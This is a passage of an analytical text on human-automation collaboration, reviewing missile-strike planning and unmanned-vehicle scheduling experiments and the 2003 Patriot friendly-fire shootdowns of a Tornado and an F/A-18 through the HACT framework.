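Boussemart and colleagues then tested the effect of time pressure, expecting people to rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. Their interface, StrikeView, let a person match missiles to missions by hand or ask the computer for a plan. It resembled Interface 2, but its search considered only a limited set of criteria beyond the hard constraints, so a rater might score the generator as 0 or −1. The search always satisfied the hard constraints but usually did not find the best plan, and the experimenters told participants this during training.

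Each participant planned two strikes, each with a five-minute deadline and more missions than missiles. In one strike, the orders stayed the same. In the other, a message from Central Command reversed the mission priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving the participant 90 seconds to revise the plan. Any pairs already made still met the hard constraints, but missiles might now be committed to the least important missions.

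The experimenters recruited 18 people, mostly MIT students, and analysed data from 16 after software faults spoiled the rest. Nine of the 16 began with the unchanged strike and seven with the reversed one. The performance score combined the share of missions covered, the firing rate and the days to port, using weights of 60, 30 and 10 for high, medium and low priority.

Participants had about twice the odds of calling the automation more often in the strike with the reversal (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). This does not mean that they made twice as many calls. For example, if half of them would call it at least once in the unchanged strike, doubling the odds would raise that share to two-thirds. The confidence interval is wide, ranging from a slight increase in the odds to more than a tripling.

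The experimenters compared the first three and a half minutes of each strike, before any orders changed, to check whether one strike was harder than the other. Neither the number of calls nor performance differed significantly in that period, so the message probably caused the extra calls.

It is less clear that time pressure caused them. The message shortened the time available, but it also gave participants a second problem to solve. Someone who calls the search once for each new set of orders would call it once in the unchanged strike and twice in the reversed one, however much time remained. The experimenters could have separated these explanations by adding a strike in which the priorities changed and participants then had a full five minutes to replan.

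Overall performance did not change significantly. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to affect it, or that extra help from the computer may have made up for the shortage of time. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right because every participant could use the search. If a group without the search had done badly after the reversal, that would have supported the second explanation.

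The experimenters also looked for changes in strategy. They used a later version of TRACS, a tool described in *Visualizing operators' cognitive strategies in multivariate optimization*, which reconstructs the steps a person takes with a planning interface. Earlier work with TRACS had found patterns of behaviour that correlated with performance in both strike planning and moonwalk planning. In StrikeView, it classified each run of three successive mouse actions, and three patterns covered about 85% of all interactions:

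- browsing the data, evaluating it and selecting an item
- browsing, selecting and creating a match by hand
- selecting a criterion, calling Automatch and evaluating the match

None of the three patterns became significantly more or less common after the reversal or between the two strikes. This is a little odd, since one of them includes a call to Automatch and participants were calling it more. Few participants called Automatch more than twice in a strike, so a real change in that pattern would have been hard to detect. Some may also have called it without first selecting a new criterion, and those calls would not count towards the pattern.

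Participants were also still learning the interface. They performed better in whichever strike came second, so Boussemart and colleagues suspected that the training had been too short. Several people said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Trained Navy planners might have responded differently, particularly if they had practised handling a change of orders.

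### Refusing the computer's plan and accepting it

Some participants refused to use the search. They disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm that the experimenters had described as suboptimal, and they usually felt they could do better by hand. Most also thought that learning how it worked was not worth the effort, which is defensible for a five-minute task. The $60 gift certificate for the best performer may also have encouraged people to look for the best possible plan when a good one would have been enough.

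Boussemart and colleagues observed that these participants tended to be the most affected when new orders changed the priorities, because they had to rethink a detailed search for the best plan with 90 seconds left. This is an impression from watching people work and talking to them afterwards, and the experimenters did not test it statistically.

In the experience of Newman and colleagues, professional planners also distrust "black box" tools they cannot control and find ways to avoid them. Their program therefore lets the strike coordinator, the officer who draws up the plan, fix part of it before the computer fills in the rest. The coordinator can assign a mission to a particular ship or even choose a specific missile. A suspicious planner can then use the search and still make the most important decisions, although Newman and colleagues draw this lesson from practice, not from an experiment.

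At the other extreme, one participant, an experienced US Air Force officer, was used to designing flight plans with a computer and accepted StrikeView's plan as good enough. People who worked this way still tried to improve the plan, but usually did not know the data well enough to change much. The reversal disrupted them less because they could get a new plan immediately.

The participant who performed best in the strike with the reversal trusted the algorithm and considered its output good enough. After the new orders arrived, this participant ran the automation and then changed the assignments of two missiles by hand.

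One person's success cannot show that trusting a planner generally produces better plans. StrikeView's search was also unusually safe to trust, because it never broke a hard constraint and its main known fault was missing some improvements. The participant could spend the remaining seconds improving the plan without first checking whether each missile could fly its mission. The airline pilots in Case 3 lacked that assurance, because the route they received could take them between two growing storms.

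## Scheduling several unmanned vehicles: who sets the pace of replanning

In the missile experiments, the planner decided when to look for a new plan. That decision is harder when vehicles are already moving, because a schedule starts going out of date as soon as somebody approves it. Engineers at MIT and Aurora Flight Sciences built a simulation called the Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (OPS-USERS), where a UxV is an unmanned vehicle of any type. In it, the computer alerts the operator when it has a better schedule. Several experiments with OPS-USERS varied how often the alerts came.

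The US military wanted one person to supervise several vehicles, but a single Predator or Shadow drone still needed a crew of two when Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research. Their paper, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describes three layers of control: keeping the aircraft stable, navigating it and managing the mission. One person can supervise several aircraft only if the computer handles most of the first two layers. Even then, management by consent can overload the operator, who has to approve everything. Management by exception reduces the work but makes automation bias more likely. Changing how often the computer requests approval can also control the workload while leaving the final choice with the operator.

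### What the operator and the vehicles do

In the experiments, one operator supervised four unmanned vehicles: a helicopter, a plane, a boat and an armed aircraft. Targets moved around an area of land and water. The vehicles had to find them, track the hostile and unknown ones, and destroy the hostile ones.

When a vehicle detected a target, the operator labelled it hostile, friendly or unknown and gave it a priority. The operator also approved every weapon launch, answered text messages from a command centre, and could mark an area on the map as a search task. The operator approved a list of tasks but could not give orders to a particular vehicle. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves, could swap them later without the operator's approval, and could continue with the approved list if they lost contact with the operator.

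The software divided the map into cells and gave each one a probability of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observed a fraction f of a cell, the software updated the cell's probability p:

p<sub>new</sub> = p × (1 − f)

For example, if a cell had a 20% chance of containing a target and a vehicle observed three-quarters of it, the chance fell to 5%. The software also allowed for targets moving between neighbouring cells, so an area a vehicle had already searched could become worth searching again.

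A vehicle with time to spare could follow the path most likely to reveal new targets, but it looked only four waypoints ahead. The vehicles replanned once a second, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. With five choices at each waypoint, there are 625 paths of four waypoints and 390,625 of eight. Because it looked only four waypoints ahead, a vehicle could keep searching nearby while a large area farther away remained unexplored. An operator looking at the whole map could notice that area and add a search task there.

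### How the vehicles bid for tasks

The vehicles divided the tasks through an auction called the consensus-based bundle algorithm. For each task, a vehicle bids the number of points the task would add to the score of its plan. In the first phase, each vehicle builds a bundle of the tasks that add the most points. In the second, neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. The two phases alternate until the assignment stops changing.

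Suppose a plane and a helicopter have three tasks between them: revisiting a tank, searching a harbour and searching a bay. Each vehicle can hold two tasks. The table shows how many points each task would add to each vehicle's plan.

| Vehicle and current plan | Tank | Harbour | Bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, empty plan | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Plane, already visiting the tank | – | 6 | 4 |
| Helicopter, empty plan | 7 | 9 | 6 |
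| Helicopter, already searching the harbour | 5 | – | 3 |

The plane first bids 10 on the tank, then 6 on the harbour. The harbour would be worth 8 points to the plane if it didn't also have to visit the tank. The helicopter first bids 9 on the harbour, then 5 on the tank. When they exchange bids, the plane wins the tank and the helicopter wins the harbour.

Each vehicle now has room for one more task, and only the bay is left. The plane bids 4 and the helicopter bids 3, so the plane gets the bay. The total score is 10 + 4 + 9 = 23 points. If the plane had kept the harbour and the helicopter had taken only the bay, the total would have been 22.

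The vehicles can settle the assignment quickly because they need to know one another's bids but not one another's routes. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) used a version in which four vehicles could divide ten tasks in less than a second, although there are more than a million ways to do so (4<sup>10</sup>). The algorithm guarantees that no two vehicles end up with the same task, as long as messages can travel between all of them. It cannot add a useful task that is missing from the list, which is why the operator's search tasks matter. If the operator asks for a search in the south, the vehicles hold the auction again with four tasks instead of three.

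### Comparing schedules on the screen

When the computer had a better schedule, a button flashed green and an alert sounded. Pressing the button opened a screen with three shapes, which represented the current schedule, the computer's proposal and a working version the operator could change. More colour in a shape meant that the vehicles would search more area and complete more tasks under that schedule.

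To change the working version, the operator dragged an unassigned task into a triangle at the centre of the screen. The computer then looked for a schedule that included the task. If there was too little time or fuel, or more important tasks needed the vehicles, the task moved back out of the triangle. The operator could accept the proposal, accept the working version or keep the current schedule. The operator could also open the screen at any time without a prompt.

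Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, scored this arrangement (2, −1, 1) on HACT. The −1 for the generator is reasonable, since the computer built the schedules and the operator could change them only by requesting tasks. But the decider should score 2, because no schedule took effect until the operator approved it. Clare's thesis later gives the decider −1, so even one rater scoring one system did not apply the scale consistently.

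The moderator's score of 2 is also debatable. The operator could start and end a round of planning at will, but the computer prompted some of the rounds, so 1 seems closer. That would make the three-tuple (1, −1, 2), whether the computer prompts every 30 seconds or every two minutes.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Thirty-one people each carried out three ten-minute missions, with prompts about every 30 seconds in one, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third (roughly 20, 13 and 5 prompts per mission). The software could usually find a theoretically better schedule every ten seconds, but the experimenters held new schedules back until the next prompt.

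The researchers had told everyone to look at the new schedule at each prompt, but only nine people did so consistently. The researchers called these nine consenters and divided the other 22 into dissenters, who mostly ignored the prompts, and mixed consenters, who followed some of them.

These names describe how people handled the timing of replanning. The consenters opened the comparison screen when the computer prompted them, but they changed about 30% of the schedules they found there. They let the computer influence the pace but still made the final choice.

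Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could overload operators and worsen the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative increased their workload and got less out of the vehicles. The experiment used a single display, so operators who opened the comparison screen to replan lost sight of the map.

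The dissenters might not have done as well as the consenters even if they had obeyed the prompts. Consenters tended to have more experience of video games, which may have helped them in other parts of the task, and people with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft tended to perform poorly. Following the prompts could therefore have been partly a sign of skill or motivation. To test whether following them improved performance, the experimenters would have needed to assign people at random to replan either only when prompted or whenever they liked.

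Some people may also have had good reasons for ignoring the computer. About 35% of participants were frustrated with the planner, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". A prompt to look at another of its schedules is mostly an interruption for someone who thinks it optimizes for the wrong goals.

### Comparing the consenters with an obedient operator

Cummings and colleagues then compared the nine consenters with one operator who always followed the computer's proposals. In 27 missions, nine at each interval, this operator opened the comparison screen at every prompt, accepted the proposal unchanged, and never added search tasks on their own initiative. Clicking through a prompt generally took less than half a second, so the study was nearly comparing people working with the planner to the planner working alone.

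| Measure | Consenters compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more. The difference was significant at 30 and 45 seconds but not at 120 |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time spent tracking targets | No measurable improvement. The planner alone kept track of targets 79–99% of the time |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference (p = 0.974) |

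The consenters were busy for an average of 44% of the mission, not counting time spent watching the screen. This is well below the 70% at which earlier research had found that performance could drop sharply.

People helped most with searching, because the planner could plan only four waypoints ahead. Tracking depended on rapid calculations of speeds, positions and return times, which the computer did well without human help. Destroying a target followed fixed rules. The armed aircraft followed the target until the order came, and the operator then approved the launch. Cummings and colleagues describe this as a task for people and automation together because the decision to fire is so grave, even though human involvement did not increase the number of targets destroyed.

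The area results suggest that the prompting interval can change what the vehicles do even when the operator has no opinion about the schedule. The obedient operator's vehicles searched more as the interval grew longer. Cummings and colleagues explain that the vehicles searched in their spare time, while new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next replan. A longer interval therefore left more time for searching but delayed those tasks.

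This explanation is plausible, but its statistical support is weak. The overall effect of the interval on area was not significant (p = 0.171). Neither was the interaction between interval and operator type (p = 0.501), which is the proper test of whether the human advantage shrank at longer intervals. A significant difference at 45 seconds and a non-significant one at 120 seconds do not by themselves show that the advantage shrank.

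### How much nine of the 31 can show

The main weakness of the comparison is that it includes only the nine consenters. The researchers justified this by noting that the consenters had performed significantly better than the other 22 operators. The gains of 30% and 50% therefore describe some of the best operators in the experiment, and an average operator would probably have gained less.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the obedient operator finds 60% of the targets, the nine consenters average 80%, and the other 22 people average 62%. The consenters find a third more than the obedient operator, but all 31 people average about 67%, only 12% more. If the other 22 had averaged 52%, the whole group would have done about as well as the obedient operator.

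The selected result still shows that people can improve on this planner, and an organisation that selects and trains its operators might be able to reproduce the gain. It does not show what would happen if an organisation gave the system to whoever was available.

The comparison also combines two kinds of human contribution. The consenters could add search tasks and could change or refuse schedules, while the obedient operator did neither. Adding a task is part of the generator's role, and refusing a schedule is part of the decider's.

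Two more groups could have separated these effects. One would add search tasks but accept every proposed schedule, and the other would change or refuse schedules but never add search tasks. The search tasks probably account for much of the gain, because the improvement was in finding targets and the planner could not plan far ahead. If that is right, giving the operator only a button for accepting or refusing schedules would lose much of the benefit.

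### Letting operators set the interval

Because so many people had ignored the fixed prompts, the researchers next let operators adjust them. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) tested this with 29 people who had used OPS-USERS before. Each completed three 15-minute missions, with prompts that initially came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could change the interval to anything from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off.

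Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, or 62%. To summarise their settings, the researchers averaged the intervals, weighting each by how long it was in force. For example, five minutes at a 30-second interval followed by ten minutes at a 90-second interval gives an average of (5 × 30 + 10 × 90) / 15 = 70 seconds.

| Starting interval | People who never changed it (of 29) | Median average setting | Median final setting |
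|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 | 93 seconds | 68.5 seconds |

The researchers call this a framing effect, meaning that the starting value influenced what people chose. Much of it may be inertia, since more than a quarter of the participants left the dial alone at every starting value. Either way, a designer can expect many operators to keep whatever interval the system starts with.

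The starting interval did not significantly affect how often people replanned on average (p = 0.466). They could ignore a prompt or open the comparison screen without one, and those who started at 120 seconds generally did not wait that long. The longer starting interval led to more variation between people. The standard deviation of their average time between replans was 13 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds when the prompts started at 30 seconds.

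Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time in missions that started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets in missions that started at 45 seconds.

This is hard to explain if people replanned about equally often in all three missions. The alerts may have been distracting even when operators ignored them. But if frequent alerts were the cause, it is odd that the average interval people set had no significant correlation with any performance measure. The three missions also used different scenarios. The paper describes these as similar in difficulty but does not report whether the researchers rotated them across the starting intervals. If each scenario always had the same starting interval, a harder scenario could have produced the same pattern.

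Workload did not differ significantly between the starting intervals, whereas shorter fixed intervals had increased it in the earlier experiment. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators used the dial to moderate their own workload. That probably explains some of the difference between the experiments, but 12 of the 29 operators never touched the dial in the 30-second mission, so ignoring the prompts may have limited workload just as well for some people. The dial did not improve overall performance.

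The best pace also depends on the operator's goal. Maere, Clare and Cummings, in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, report that when operators replanned more, the system destroyed more targets but tracked targets less well. This makes sense if replanning releases new attack tasks sooner and interrupts other work. No single interval can be best for both goals, and an operator who can adjust the interval still has to know which goal matters more at the moment.

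### When people and the planner want different things

Changing the pace of replanning does not help an operator who disagrees with the planner's objective function, because each new schedule will have the same priorities.

Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft. In some versions of the interface, they could change the weights the planner gave to five factors: target value, risk, share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time.

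The best plans, judged by those two factors alone, came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. But participants rated the interface with the most control highest and trusted its plans more. They said in later discussions that they had also considered other things, including how much risk they would accept.

Suppose one plan destroys a set of targets in 50 minutes with a 20% chance of losing an aircraft, and another takes 55 minutes with a 5% chance. The first will score better on time and target value. Many people would sensibly choose the second and score worse. But if the commander has already accepted the risk and needs the targets destroyed quickly, choosing the second plan means disregarding the instructions. The experiment had no separate measure of overall plan quality, so it cannot show whether the participants' judgement made the plans better or worse.

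The planning was also unhurried. Each search took 20 to 30 seconds, and people had up to 15 minutes to make a plan. In OPS-USERS, by contrast, an operator would have to change the planner's priorities while the vehicles were moving.

### Changing the objective function during a mission

To test this, Clare and colleagues divided 30 people, mostly students, into three groups of ten. One group used a planner with a fixed objective function. Another could choose one of five goals at a time, and the third could choose any combination of them. The goals were covering the area, carrying out the operator's search and waiting tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

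Selected goals had a weight of 1 and unselected goals had a weight of 0.05, except destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the planner would not schedule an attack the operator did not want. As an example, two schedules might differ only in their scores for area and tracking, which each range from 0 to 1, and the planner might add up the weighted scores.

| Selected goal | Schedule A (area 0.8, tracking 0.4) | Schedule B (area 0.5, tracking 0.9) | Planner's choice |
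|---|---|---|---|
| Area only | 0.82 | 0.545 | A |
| Tracking only | 0.44 | 0.925 | B |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.4 | B |

Someone who cares about both goals can select both and get B immediately. If they could select only one at a time, they might have to switch between the goals to find an acceptable schedule. Clare expected the new controls to raise the decider's score, but they fit better as a change to the generator, because changing the weights affects which schedules the computer produces, not who can choose or veto them.

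Each person completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the instructions stayed the same throughout. In the other, they changed every five minutes:

- At the start, operators had to cover as much area as possible and destroy nothing.
- From five minutes, they had to search the southern part of the map and then track known targets, still without destroying any.
- From ten minutes, the priorities were close tracking, saving fuel and destroying hostile targets, in that order.
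- From 15 minutes, destroying all hostile targets was a high priority.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall performance. They searched similar areas, found and tracked similar numbers of targets and, where the researchers could compare them, destroyed similar numbers. Other results did differ, and the table gives averages from the mission with changing instructions.

| Measure | Fixed function | One goal at a time | Any combination |
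|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found in the first five minutes (of 10) | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Rating of own performance (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| People who destroyed a target while this was forbidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The single-goal group found targets fastest when finding them was the only priority. But over the two missions, its members changed the objective function an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for the group that could combine goals. Clare and colleagues think this switching created more chances for mistakes, which may be why three people in the single-goal group broke the rule about destroying targets. Operators had to approve every launch, but this veto did not prevent the errors.

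The group that could combine goals scored best on both measures of situation awareness. Choosing goals may have made its members think more about what the mission required. But each person answered only two questions in this mission, so 95% and 70% are 19 and 14 correct answers out of 20.

A flaw in the interface also put the fixed-function group at a disadvantage. Its planner kept prompting operators to approve destroying targets while the instructions forbade it. Clicking "Cancel" changed the target's label from hostile to unknown, and many people did not change it back. Clare left this group out of the comparison of targets destroyed in that mission, but the extra prompts could have affected other results too. For example, the group took about 22 seconds to answer the first question, compared with 9 in the other groups. The flaw cannot explain the whole difference in relabelling, because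 the group also did worse in the mission with constant instructions, at 40% against 65% for the group that could combine goals.

Clare also counted about 36 statistical tests, so a few low p-values could easily have arisen by chance. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0014. At that threshold, the differences in awareness are no longer significant, but the combination group still rated its own performance and confidence significantly higher than the fixed-function group did.

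The most secure finding is therefore that people who could combine goals felt more confident and thought they had done better, although their overall results were no better. Ignoring the planner was a common problem in the first experiment. Greater confidence could encourage operators to work with it, but could also make them check its schedules less carefully. One participant who could combine goals still wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

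Changing the instructions seems to have mattered more than changing the objective function. Participants found an average of 90% of the targets in the mission with changing instructions and 81% in the other. The fixed-function group improved the most, from 72% to 90%, although its members could not change the planner's goals. The new instructions were to concentrate on searching at the start, which may explain the improvement. Participants also had to reconsider their priorities every five minutes, which is a form of moderation. A mission that repeated the same instruction every five minutes would help to show whether the reminder alone was enough.

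## The Patriot missile system and the human veto

Patriot is a US Army system that defends against aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode it fires unless the crew intervenes, whereas an operator who ignored the computer in the vehicle-scheduling experiments kept the old schedule. HACT's designers use Patriot as an example of automation that leaves people little except a veto. They score it (−2, −2, 1) and say that the operator has about 15 seconds to stop a launch. They also blame that short window for the deaths of three allied airmen, whom Patriot batteries killed by mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The official accounts only partly fit this explanation.

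### From a radar track to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority can grant or withhold permission to fire. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) divides the decision into four steps.

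1. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it from its flight path and other signs. One of these is its reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which asks an aircraft to identify itself.
2. The crew adds what it knows from elsewhere and applies the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when it may fire.
3. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
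4. The missile flies to the target, and the operator can still abort it on the way.

By HACT's definitions, semi-automatic mode is management by consent and has a score of (−2, −2, 2). The designers' score of (−2, −2, 1) fits only automatic mode, which is management by exception.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and classification errors are much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complex for a person to control directly. Hawley's main criticism is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, so operators have few chances to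 influence how the system conducts an engagement.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was heading straight for the battery. The object did not respond to the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The crew fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

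The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's finding that the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The criteria covered many types of missile from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, adds that operational testing had already revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

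The crew had about a minute to decide and little information beyond the computer's classification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. It could check the encrypted Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if the fault had disabled every mode.

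*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that a separate investigation by US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew. The RAF board agreed that a working Mode 4 would have prevented the engagement, but it also listed seven other groups of factors. The longer list is more useful to a designer, because if only that aircraft's IFF had been repaired, the next aircraft with a fault would have faced the same broad criteria and the same isolated crew.

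The Ministry does not name the battery's operating mode, but its summary says that the crew launched the missile and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had delayed. This suggests semi-automatic mode, in which the system does not fire until a person acts. Hawley's account suggests automatic mode, since it describes batteries as remaining in that mode after the incident. The Ministry's wording is probably the better evidence for this engagement because it concerns what this crew did.

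### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They had batteries keep the engagement system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed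 while flying back to an aircraft carrier.

The director either did not know that making the launchers ready would start an engagement or forgot it under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, and doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18.

Central Command published a summary of its findings in December 2004. As Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries, concluding that the batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile and that soldiers had violated standard procedures. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary explained neither the mistake nor the violations. But Hawley maintains that the crews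 followed their training. He and the investigators could both be right if the training differed from the written procedures, but the summary lacks the detail to settle the question.

Reports from two batteries may have seemed to confirm each other. Suppose each of two radars has a 1% chance of showing a false missile at a given moment. If their errors are independent, both will show one at the same time only once in 10,000 moments. If the same interference affects both, the figure could be close to one in 100. A second report is therefore much weaker evidence if it may have the same cause as the first. The problem may also have affected more than one flight. Riggs (2004), a CBS-11 reporter who had accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

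### Was the veto 15 seconds long?

Neither incident fits the account in which operators had 15 seconds to veto a launch and failed to act in time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and seems to have approved the launch. For the F/A-18, neither Hawley nor Central Command's published findings give a time, and the director was not deciding whether to veto a launch, because the order was only meant to prepare the launchers. Fifteen seconds may well be realistic for some other automatic engagements.

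The Tornado engagement looks like (−2, −2, 2), if the Ministry's description is right. The F/A-18 engagement is harder to score. While the launchers were on standby, people had to act before anything could fire, so the decider score was in effect 2, and people also had some control over the pace. Once the launchers were ready, the score became (−2, −2, 1). A single order caused this change, and the person who gave it did not realise that it would.

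A longer window would have helped the Tornado because its flight path was about to change, and with that new information the computer would probably have corrected itself. For a ghost track, extra time would have helped only if the crew had used it to consult a source that the interference did not affect, such as another type of radar or a controller who knew where the Navy's aircraft were.

Giving people more time is not enough if they cannot use the information they have. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Ding, the crew decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Aegis had correct data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show how fast the altitude was changing,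 so operators had to calculate this themselves from successive readings during combat.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

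With about 60 batteries in the region and 41,000 friendly flights, batteries could have observed a friendly flight up to 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million times. Two mistaken shootdowns are less than one per million such observations. The true error rate was higher because no battery could have seen every flight, but even a very rare error can kill people when a system has so many chances to make it.

The crews would have had a different impression. Patriot fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 82% of its engagements were correct. (Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, including one in which Patriot did not fire.) But all nine real missiles were ballistic, and the only target in these accounts that Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, one of the two friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned to trust the system against ballistic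 missiles had no comparable reason to trust it when it identified a target as an anti-radiation missile.

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the war. The protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack, and crews had learned to trust the software. The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

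### Would requiring a human decision have helped?

HACT's designers propose a redesign along similar lines. They would raise the decider score to 2, so that only a person could make the final choice. People would also do more of the generator's work, while automation would continue to set the pace because intercepting a missile is urgent. If people and automation shared the generator's work equally, the three-tuple would be (−2, 0, 2).

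The new decider score would probably have made the most difference in the F/A-18 case. Making a launcher ready would have been separate from firing it, so the director would have had to approve the launch as a second step. The director might still have approved it, since the screen showed a missile and a second battery had reported one.

For the Tornado, the new score would have changed little if the crew was already making the decision. Sharing the generator's role looks more promising. The designers do not specify how to do it, but commanders could, for example, have narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles to fit only those Iraq might have. They could have done this before the war, when nobody had to decide within a minute. The crew could also have contributed aircraft routes and controllers' reports if its communications had worked. Without them, the crew had almost nothing to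 add to the computer's analysis, whatever the generator score.

The proposal to keep automated pacing is open to some doubt. The RAF board says that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and engage early, and that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The crew would have faced a hard deadline against a real anti-radiation missile, but nothing in the board's account suggests that it had to fire as early as it did. The software could instead show the latest time at which an intercept would still work, and recheck the classification just before then. This would keep the pacing automated while giving the crew a reason to wait.

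People make the same kind of mistake, as a third incident shows. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

### When silence means "do not fire"

Requiring approval also changes what happens when the crew cannot decide in time. In the invented example below, a battery receives 100 alarms. The crew decides on half of the real alarms and half of the false ones, and is right 90% of the time. The default rule applies to the rest.

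| Alarms | If the crew is silent | Friendly aircraft fired at | Real missiles not fired at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real, 20 friendly | Fire | 11 | 4 |
| 80 real, 20 friendly | Do not fire | 1 | 44 |
| 20 real, 80 friendly | Fire | 44 | 1 |
| 20 real, 80 friendly | Do not fire | 4 | 11 |

When most alarms are real, requiring approval spares 10 friendly aircraft but lets 40 more missiles through unopposed, so it is the better rule only if hitting a friendly aircraft is more than four times as bad as not firing at a missile. When most alarms are false, requiring approval spares 40 friendly aircraft and lets 10 more missiles through, so it is the better rule unless not firing at a missile is more than four times as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft.

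The harm from a missile that isn't intercepted varies widely. Some land in empty desert, but in 1991 a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot failed to intercept it because a software timing error had grown during long continuous operation. In 2003 the coalition also feared chemical warheads.

The share of real alarms in 2003 is unknown. Nine of the 11 engagements were against real missiles, but that count leaves out any false tracks that crews ignored or that disappeared before a launch. If there were many of these, the true share could have been closer to the lower half of the table.

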